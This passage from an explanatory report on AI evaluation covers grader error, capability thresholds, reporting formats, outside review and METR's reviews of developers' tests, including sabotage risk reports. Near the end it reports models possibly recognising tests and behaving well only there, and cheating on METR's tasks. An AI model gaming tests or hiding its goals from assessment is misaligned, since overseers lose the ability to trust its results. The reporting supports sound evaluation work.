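An assistant whose true accuracy matches the last column would pass about half the time, assuming all answers are independent. The extra 10,000 answers therefore lower the required accuracy by only about one point. The much larger gap between the second and third rows, which Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap", comes from estimating the grader's error rates from 250 answers. Having the model grade another 100,000 answers would hardly reduce this gap, but having people mark more answers would. Prior limits on how bad the grader can be also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a constrained estimate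 to the same combination of a small human-marked sample and a large model-graded one.

When the grader is poor, human marks alone make a better test. Feng and colleagues derived the condition under which this happens and found the expected pattern on two collections of toxic comments and one set of safety conversations. Their own method usually certified fewer of the good systems than prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the grader's average error from the score. They argue that their method is still useful because it shows which of the grader's errors is causing the problem.

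Their summary describes a guaranteed limit on the chance of certifying a bad system, but the theorem allows that chance to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The approximation is least reliable for rare failures, where a guarantee would be most valuable. If 1% of answers are dangerous, 250 human-marked answers will contain about two or three dangerous ones, far too few to estimate how often the grader catches them. An evaluator who tries several graders should also choose among them using separate data.

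### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

In 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that ties a model's abilities to required safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Two of the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concern chemical and biological weapons, and neither is defined by a test score. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones.

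The threshold for automated AI research is closer to being numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work.

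An evaluator can rule out a capability only if the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold and the tests are hard enough that a model with the capability would score visibly higher than one without it. METR (2026) lacked hard enough tests in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It would have needed more hard tasks, which it did not have ready.

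METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend, Anthropic had supplied a little more supporting evidence, and the model had made mistakes of judgement. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Those mistakes are evidence for METR's conclusion, because a good researcher would make fewer of them. The trend is weaker evidence, because the results could not rule out that Mythos 5 was well above it. Such a model might also have reached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

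Later decisions also rested on judgement. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the more widely available version, with the same biological safeguards as an earlier model. Keeping the safeguards limits the harm if the judgement is wrong. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

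In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these documents closely, disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its AI research threshold. He cited an estimate METR had published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold and possibly up to threefold. This may not be the quantity in the policy, since Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, and doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. If it is the same quantity, the estimate is just below the threshold of two but its range extends well above it, and the definition has no rule for that case. The model would be below the threshold under simple acceptance, but would count as having crossed it under a rule that required evidence of being below it.

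### Numbers in advance or judgement afterwards

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but calls such judgments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed this decision. In one Anthropic exercise, specialists had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Without a figure fixed in advance, a developer can always describe the latest rise as modest, and a series of modest rises can cross any threshold. Publishing the numbers would also let outsiders check the decision.

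Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, and admits that they may disagree about what a good argument is. The tests go out of date quickly. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low already involved judgement calls, because the model scored near the maximum on many tests. Scores can also be wrong for unforeseen reasons, as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed.

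The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped many earlier commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes inside the company, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake. GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

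OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the standard version of the larger model did not reach the company's "indicative thresholds" for high capability. OpenAI then trained versions of that model to be as dangerous as an attacker could make them. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and decided that these versions did not reach high capability either. METR, which reviewed the method, asked for clearer criteria.

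The developers have good reasons not to set a score years ahead, but they can still set one for each test shortly before they run it. Anthropic could have announced that any report scoring at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility would count as evidence for CB-2. If a report had then scored 6 and the company still thought the model fell short, it could have overridden the result and published its reasons.

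## Writing the result down

The leaflet test was first reported as "83%, passed". Pharmacists have since re-marked the answers, the seller has repeated seven questions, and the verdict is now "inconclusive". The evidence for these changes is spread across emails, software logs and a contract. Unless someone collects it in one place, the buyer's next manager will find only the original result.

### A record for the leaflet test

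A complete record needs ten fields.

| Field | Question it answers | Leaflet test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is the score meant to show? | When a customer asks in English about a medicine the buyer sells, and the printed leaflet answers the question, the assistant answers correctly at least 80% of the time. The claim excludes diagnosis and advice on combining medicines |
| Dataset | Which tasks, and where did they come from? | Version 1.1, June 2026. Five questions on each of 80 leaflets, a random sample of the buyer's 1,200. Two pharmacists who work for the seller wrote the questions, which are private |
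| System and configuration | What exactly took the test? | Release of 14 May 2026, with the same filter that customers will have, medium reasoning, temperature 0.3, no web access and one attempt per question. Full settings attached |
| Metric and grader | How did the answers become a number? | Share of answers fully correct. The 20 refusals and eight timeouts count as wrong. Two pharmacists marked every answer and a third settled disagreements. Nobody recorded how often the first two disagreed |
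| Result | What was the score, and how uncertain is it? | 321 of 400, or 80.25% (95% interval 74.5% to 86.0%, allowing for grouping by leaflet). Single-fact questions: 303 of 360. Questions that combine two parts of a leaflet: 18 of 40 |
| Threshold and decision rule | What did the system have to score, and who decided? | 80%, set by the buyer's head pharmacist on 4 May 2026, before the test. The contract had no rule for uncertainty. Verdict: inconclusive |
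| Validity checks | Why believe that the method measures the claim? | Done: outside check of the reference answers, transcript review. Not done: a test with customers' own questions |
| Limitations | What could mislead a reader? | Questions that combine two parts make up 10% of the test but perhaps 40% of what customers ask. The assistant opened the reference answers on seven questions. The seller repeated those, and two became wrong |
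| Conflicts of interest | Who gains from the score? | The seller's staff wrote the questions and ran the test. The buyer paid the pharmacists who marked the answers |
| Reviewer | Who outside has checked the method? | Nobody yet |

"83%, passed" covers only the result and the verdict, and both have changed.

Entries such as "nobody yet" and "not done" are worth writing out, because a blank could mean that the evaluator skipped the check, lost the result or thought the question irrelevant.

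The two partial scores are probably the most useful numbers in the record. The assistant got 84.2% of the single-fact questions right and 45% of those that combine two parts. With the customers' expected mix, its accuracy would be 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 45%, or 68.5%. The earlier estimate of 72% used the model grader's marks. The margin of error is about 7 points, or up to 10 when the grouping by leaflet is taken into account, so even the top of the range is below 80%.

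The 40% is only a guess. Based on the same partial scores, the assistant's expected accuracy falls below 80% if combining questions make up more than about 11% of what customers ask. Before paying for another 400 test questions, the buyer should read a few hundred real customer questions and count how many are combining questions.

Most people will see no more than one line of the record, so the evaluator should write that line too. For the leaflet test, it could read "80% correct on 400 leaflet questions (95% interval 74.5% to 86.0%), inconclusive against a requirement of 80%, and probably lower with customers."

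### Formats that already exist

Evaluators can use an existing form instead of designing their own. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish about new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse. It has 28 criteria in six groups, a three-page template for developers and a scoring guide for outsiders judging a report.

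Many of STREAM's criteria match fields in the leaflet record, such as the number of items, the model version and the uncertainty, and others would improve the record. The seller would have to show an example question with the assistant's answer, which tells a reader more about difficulty than a description does. It would also have to state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered them before the test. Developers should also predict how well models will do in the near future, describe any serious disagreement about the results, and state how long staff had to interpret them before release. The time matters because developers often test on tight commercial schedules, and staff are more likely to make mistakes when they are rushed.

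STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest. The gap matters less when readers know that the developer wrote the report, but some of the tests in such reports come from contractors.

Evaluation Cards, the system behind the large survey by Reuel and colleagues, is for people who compare results from many sources. Its software combines results from *Every Eval Ever*, a shared data format and public repository for evaluation runs, with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It labels each score with up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is for the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Reporting the leaflet assistant's results this way would replace its 80.25% with 84.2% on one part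 and 45% on the other.

The cards also flag missing settings, gaps in the documentation, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it differ. Researchers and policymakers see different versions of the same card. The platform leaves out most decisions that come before the run, such as pilot tests and commitments to a protocol, because they rarely appear in published documents.

The principles from ISED, the Canadian department, apply to any evaluator and any kind of evaluation. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the test's purpose and the setting it applies to, the method, the system's specifications, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. The purpose includes the kind of user, because a score from one attempt by an ordinary customer supports a different claim from a score after hundreds of attempts by someone trying to get around the safeguards.

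The fourth format is part of draft AI 800-2, a voluntary guide that NIST wrote mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. According to Princeton University, its section on results has three practices. The first is to analyse the results statistically and quantify the uncertainty. The second is to share details and data, and to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The third is to qualify claims. The draft also lists publishing transcripts as an emerging practice.

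| Format | Main users | What it provides | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers who publish model reports, and people who judge them | 28 criteria, a template and a scoring guide | Conflicts of interest |
| Evaluation Cards | People who compare results from many sources | A database that software fills in | Most decisions before the run |
| ISED's principles | Any evaluator | Five things to disclose, and advice on what to withhold | Thresholds and decision rules |
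| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Technical staff who run automated benchmarks | Practices for the whole process, from objectives to reporting | Studies with human participants |

ISED's list with a threshold field added would be enough for the leaflet buyer. A developer reporting on biological weapons should use STREAM, because it has the most specific questions and outsiders can score the answers.

### What the public comments criticised

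NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. The guidance appears still to be a draft. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) linked to the January version, and the recent news that NIST listed on 5 December did not include a final one. (AI 800-3, on statistical models, is a separate publication.)

Besides asking for repeated attempts, the researchers at Princeton University criticised the reliance on averages. They want reports to include the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. In the leaflet record's total of 79 wrong answers, a wrong storage temperature counts the same as a tenfold overdose. The pharmacists have already read every answer, so they could sort the errors by possible harm in perhaps an afternoon.

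The Princeton group also considers transcripts necessary for judging safety, as well as useful for repeating a test. When it searched the transcripts of customer-service agents for broken rules, it found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which final scores would not have revealed.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups want evaluations to report separate results by race, sex, religion and other legally protected categories whenever a system affects housing, lending, health care or similar matters. They signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if nobody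 decides at the start to look for discrimination.

Reporting results separately for each group requires many more questions, which the letter does not discuss. If the leaflet test's 400 questions represented ten groups of customers equally, each group would have 40 questions and a margin of error of about 12 points, so the test would reveal only very large differences between groups. This is a reason to use a larger test when discrimination is a serious risk, and to report the confidence interval for each group.

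NFHA's staff read the raw data and found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed, so a record should state how much of the output a person read. NFHA also worried that the company providing its grader model might withdraw it, which would make the evaluation impossible to repeat. An evaluator can reduce that risk by recording every answer and verdict and keeping a set of human-marked answers for checking a replacement grader.

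The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly use evaluation results, and asked NIST to consider readers without technical training. The one-line summary is mostly for these readers.

### When the evaluation involves people

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which suit structured tasks with checkable answers. They work less well when a person is part of the process, as the trade publication Executive Gov notes in its summary of the AI 800-2 draft. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026) offers guidance for one such case. ("SI" appears to stand for super intelligence, which is now a topic heading on NIST's website.) The comment period runs from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027.

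An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they already have, such as a search engine. Developers use these studies to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The new draft therefore extends NIST's guidance from what a system can do alone to what people can do with it.

The usual design is a randomised trial. Suppose the buyer randomly assigns 200 customers to get a leaflet and another 200 to get the leaflet plus the assistant, then asks everyone what dose they would take. If 150 in the first group and 166 in the second are right, the uplift is 8 percentage points, from 75% to 83%. The margin of error is 7.9 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points. This test comes much closer than the 400 questions to showing whether patients take the right dose.

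The record for an uplift study should also state how the researchers recruited people, what the comparison group could use, how many people dropped out, and whether those with the assistant used it. If half the comparison group had consulted another chatbot, the measured uplift would be too small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, examine methodological problems of uplift studies and possible solutions. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt methods from medicine, economics and psychology. They add a principle about transparency and repeatability to an established framework of four kinds of validity.

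### How much published reports leave out

The survey figures from Reuel and colleagues are striking, but their meaning depends on how the software counted. The results came from 30 organisations.

An entry counts toward the 96.5% that lacked a basic setting whether it gave the temperature but left out the maximum answer length or gave no settings at all. The figure therefore shows that complete entries are rare, but not how much the others leave out.

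The median documentation score of 10.7% is harder to interpret. The software found no matching descriptive record for two thirds of the benchmarks. If those benchmarks scored lowest, as one would expect, the median benchmark is among them, and the 10.7% mostly reflects how many descriptions the software found rather than how well a typical benchmark is documented.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where more than one organisation had reported, their scores diverged in 51.9% of cases. Both figures depend on software matching names correctly, because one source may write "gpt-4" where another writes "OpenAI GPT-4". A missed match makes two reports on the same pair look like single reports on two different pairs, which raises the 98.2%. Wrongly merging two versions of a model creates false disagreements, which would raise the 51.9%.

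Information can also get lost when results are added to the database. Every Eval Ever has converters for the output of widely used testing software, and volunteers contribute other results. A setting that a developer mentions only in an appendix to a PDF stays blank unless someone enters it. This may partly explain the finding that reflects worst on developers, which is that their own reports contained none of the basic settings when an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark. A language model writes the benchmark descriptions from papers and online repositories, and although the software checks them for factual consistency, some errors probably remain.

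Reading reports by hand avoids these problems but covers far fewer reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately, marking each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the disagreements and voted on the few that remained. They also sent the results to the companies and gave them a chance to object.

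No report came close to meeting the whole standard. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met in at least one report, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others.

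None of the reports included an example question, fully described the elicitation, or specified which results would have disproved its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so generally that readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning.

Google DeepMind's results were also hard to judge because its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the others. For one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

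The virology test also shows how much the question format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have had a ceiling that hid the difference. OpenAI's report was accurate and stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But a reader who did not know about the possible ceiling could still have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

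The three graders had all helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the grading required judgement. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies could not have aimed to meet it. Reed and colleagues also picked companies that already disclosed more than most, so the average report in 2025 was probably worse. The reports they graded are now about a year and a half old, and formats change with almost every model, so the study is a poor basis for judging current reports. It does confirm, by a different method, the survey's main finding that reports usually leave out details of how the developer ran the test.

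### What to withhold, and from whom

ISED recommends disclosing as much as possible but says evaluators may need to withhold three kinds of material. Some datasets contain dangerous information, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Findings from attacks on a system's safeguards can serve as instructions for others. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them.

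A developer can use released questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a dataset to reduce contamination substantially, though how large is still disputed. Publishing a single example question adds little risk by comparison, and the evaluator can remove it from future tests.

Secrecy makes a result harder to check, so ISED suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. If the buyer holds the questions for the next leaflet test, the levels could be as follows.

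| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The full record, an account of how pharmacists wrote and checked the questions, and 20 example questions that the buyer will not use again |
| An outside reviewer or regulator | Also all the questions, answers, marks and transcripts, under a confidentiality agreement |
| The seller | The public material, plus a description of the errors by type, such as missed kidney warnings |

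The seller's row involves a compromise. Developers need detailed findings to fix faults, as ISED says. But if the buyer hands over every question the assistant got wrong, the seller can correct those answers and leave the underlying weakness in place. The buyer could instead release a few of the failed questions for each type of error and replace those questions before the next test.

To keep hazardous tests checkable, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. When Reed and colleagues graded reports, they treated a withheld detail as reported if the developer had given a security reason and the report included such a statement. The statement should be specific, because readers learn little from "We have reviewed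 the evaluation." A statement such as "we read all 33 questions, and 20 of them require planning" would answer the objection to Anthropic's test.

The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions have not changed.

Reports should give a specific reason for each omission, because "for security" can be used to hide embarrassing details as well as dangerous ones. They should nearly always include the number of questions, the model version and the confidence interval, which seldom help anyone build a weapon or cheat on a test.

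### Are checklists worth the trouble?

People who run evaluations already write model reports, papers and blog posts, so filling in another form means entering the same facts again. Reuel and colleagues, who favour better documentation, concede that developers have not widely adopted such forms. Their review of 52 papers produced 730 separate recommendations, more than anyone will follow before publishing a score.

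The testing program can fill in much of the record automatically, including the model version, the settings, the number of items and the score. A person has to write the claim, the limitations and any conflicts of interest, but for the leaflet test these come to less than a page. ISED also says that disclosure should be proportionate to the risk. A developer informally comparing two drafts of a prompt needs the settings and the interval, and can skip most of the rest.

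A shared form may also save time. McCaslin and colleagues argue that when several teams are testing a model under pressure, they won't have to argue about what to include if they have a fixed list. They note that reporting standards for clinical trials have helped in medicine, though they admit that not every lesson will carry over to AI.

Thoughtless answers are a more serious worry. "Results may not generalise" could be written about any evaluation, so it tells the reader nothing specific about this one. A useful entry states the problem, its direction and, if possible, its size. For example, the leaflet record can give an estimate of 68.5% for the customers' mix of questions. STREAM's scoring guide discourages empty answers by setting a minimum for partial credit and a higher standard for full credit. Developers could still learn to write to satisfy the guide, and ISED warns that rigid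 formats encourage gaming.

It also helps if the evaluator fills in the claim, dataset, planned settings, threshold and decision rule before the run and saves a dated copy. If the leaflet buyer had done this, the missing decision rule would have been obvious in May, when both sides could still have agreed on one calmly.

A careful and complete record can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A record can also be false. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars and could still have completed any reporting form about them. Catching a false record takes someone outside the company who can examine the method and compare the record with the logs. No such person has yet reviewed the leaflet test.

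## Having the method reviewed from outside

Someone in the seller's own company could check the leaflet test more quickly and cheaply than an outsider, but would probably miss many of the faults that the authors missed.

People who work together tend to share assumptions. The two pharmacists who wrote the questions assumed that customers mostly want single facts, so 90% of the test questions call for one. Another pharmacist from the same office might have read all 400 questions and found them clear and accurate without noticing the assumption.

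An interest in the outcome can bias a check even when everyone is honest. Suppose the grader had wrongly passed 20 answers and wrongly failed 20 others, leaving the total correct. A seller disappointed by the score might recheck only the answers marked wrong. It would correct the 20 that deserved to pass and raise the score by five points. Each correction would be justified, but the new score would be too high because the 20 wrongly passed answers would still count.

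Authors can also choose the analysis after seeing the results. The seller could count refusals and timeouts as wrong, leave out only the timeouts, or leave out both. It could give partial credit or not, and it had three ways to treat the seven answers the assistant gave after opening the folder of reference answers. That makes 18 possible scores. Going by the pharmacists' marks, the strictest choices give 79.0%, while leaving out refusals and timeouts and counting the seven answers as successes gives 86.8%. A team that has seen both numbers will tend to find the arguments for the higher one more convincing. A dated plan limits this freedom only if somebody compares it with what the team did.

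OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the benefits of outside assessment. This protection is partial, since a reviewer from the same field may share some of the authors' assumptions.

### What each kind of review can catch

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument. Others test the same claim by a different method. Outsiders can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, but if they help design a test, they become its co-authors, so someone else should check it.

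| Kind of review | What the outsiders do | What they could catch in the leaflet case | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Run the same test again | A coding mistake, or a score that depends on an unrecorded setting | A flaw in the design, such as too few questions that combine two parts of a leaflet |
| Methodology review | Examine how the evaluator designed, ran and interpreted the test | That design flaw, or marking rules that accept a wrong dose | A fault that appears only when the software runs |
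| Testing by a different method | Use their own questions, or attack the safeguards | A score that holds only for the seller's style of question | The reason why two tests disagree |
| Holistic review | Follow the argument from the evidence to the decision | The guess that one wrong answer in 500 leads to a harmful dose | A difference between the documents and the actual product |

Replication is hard because outsiders need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders usually re-run only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The leaflet score of 80.25% would qualify. The Forum's members are among the companies that outsiders assess. Its report describes what those members do or are considering, so it is a useful guide to the kinds of review but doesn't set a standard for them.

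### Re-running a test: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% in a test OpenAI ran itself. No other model had passed 2%. After o3's public release in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used a better harness or more computing per problem. OpenAI had also apparently used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 was also a different model, tuned for use in products, according to ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December on a different benchmark.

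The change of problems can't explain the whole gap if the 290 included the original 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, 45 out of 290 would be 15.5%, well above what Epoch AI measured. The model, the harness or the computing budget must then have caused much of the gap, and OpenAI had said in December that the high score came from aggressive computing settings. Both scores may therefore be correct, but the re-run showed that anyone who expected the public o3 to solve a quarter of the problems would have been badly misled.

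OpenAI's involvement in the benchmark also raised a question that a re-run could not answer. On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about the funding. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI also said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have pushed harder for openness.

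None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But if it had, rerunning them would have produced the same inflated score. Comparing o3's results on the held-out problems with its results on the others is a better check.

### The steps of a methodology review

Suppose the leaflet buyer hires a statistician and a hospital pharmacist who have never worked for the seller. Their review has six steps.

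1. **Scope.** The two sides agree in writing what the reviewers will examine. Here it is whether the test supports the 80% claim, and the decision to buy is excluded.
2. **Materials.** The reviewers receive the full record, the questions, the pharmacists' marks, the transcripts and the software logs.
3. **Questions.** They ask about anything unclear, in writing, and request the evidence behind the answers that matter most.
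4. **Recommendations.** They rank these by urgency, so that the seller doesn't do the five easiest and ignore the one that could change the verdict.
5. **Response.** The buyer and seller reply to each recommendation, and give a reason when they decline one.
6. **Publication.** The buyer publishes the review with the responses. If the record changes as a result, the original review stays available.

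The reviewers make four recommendations.

| Recommendation | Urgency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Count how many real customer questions combine two parts of a leaflet | High | Done: 114 of 300 questions to the buyer's telephone line, or 38% |
| Agree on a decision rule before the next test | High | Done: 85% or more will pass |
| Work out how often the first two pharmacists disagreed | Medium | Done: on 22 of the 400 answers |
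| Reword half the questions in the way customers write | Medium | Declined for this test because of the cost, planned for the next |

The count replaces the guess of 40%. With the measured mix of questions, the assistant's expected accuracy is about 69%, and the top of the range is still just below 80%. If the third pharmacist had settled two of the 22 disagreements against the assistant instead of in its favour, its score would have been 319, one short of the requirement.

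The reviewers found the first problem by comparing the test with the claim. Re-running the 400 questions would not have revealed it. They could have made the comparison before the seller ran anything. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that methodology reviews are most valuable early, while the design can still change.

### The gpt-oss review

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, it experimented with deliberately dangerous versions of the model, covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The experiments required large-scale retraining, and OpenAI says few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills to repeat them. It therefore asked METR and other outsiders to review and criticise the method before it released the model.

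METR published its account in October 2025. OpenAI had shared an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a retrained model. OpenAI used o4-mini, an earlier model, for these tests because it was still developing the method. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. This was a good time to suggest changes, but the reviewers commented before the main experiments on gpt-oss-120b and later had to rely on what OpenAI published and told them about those experiments.

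The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit would have ruled out most new studies with human participants, for example. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask whether an attacker with more resources than the one it had assumed, such as a biology start-up, could make the model more dangerous.

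METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In one of the six, METR asked for further checks on a test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model was already close to the company's threshold for "High" capability and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The laboratory test was the fourth, so it could easily have decided how OpenAI classified a new model. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and re-ran all the models. The correction made the models look less dangerous, which shows that a safety review can find errors in either direction.

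OpenAI also added training data that was more like this test, stated its assumptions about the attacker's money and skills, and showed results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

| Type of recommendation | Adopted, by METR's count | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 1 | None were urgent |
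| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI's model card puts the number of adopted recommendations at nine. METR mentions that figure but does not explain why its own table adds up to eight. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted a recommendation that METR rated as only partly addressed. METR was also generous in places. It had asked for graphs showing how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing power, and it counted the request as met when OpenAI supplied them for only one evaluation.

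By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11. The ranking may have worked as intended, but the deadline may have mattered as much, because new evaluations take time and OpenAI adopted only two of the six requests for additional evaluations.

The partly addressed recommendation was probably the most important for outside readers. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore judge whether OpenAI tried hard enough to make the model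 dangerous, but not how close the result came to the threshold.

METR had also compared the published paper with the earlier draft on this point. OpenAI, which had to approve the account before publication, asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the edit and says its conclusions did not change.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the danger from particular models is low. The reviews are holistic. For each main claim, METR assesses the information behind it and the quality of the reasoning, and says whether it agrees. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty to a claim but leaves the report's main conclusion standing, and "critical" if it would probably change that conclusion.

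In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging people's work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low "but not negligible". Neither review found a critical issue.

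In its reviews for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, METR disputed how much Anthropic could learn from its tests of the models' behaviour. The reviewers thought Opus 4 might recognise a test and behave well because of it, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. This doubt had grown by the time of Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment. METR marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain", pointing to bad behaviour that the assessment had missed, including cheating on METR's tasks.

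The longest-running dispute was about a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and it reported that none thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on these answers to rule out dangerous abilities because most of its automated tests had become too easy for the model.

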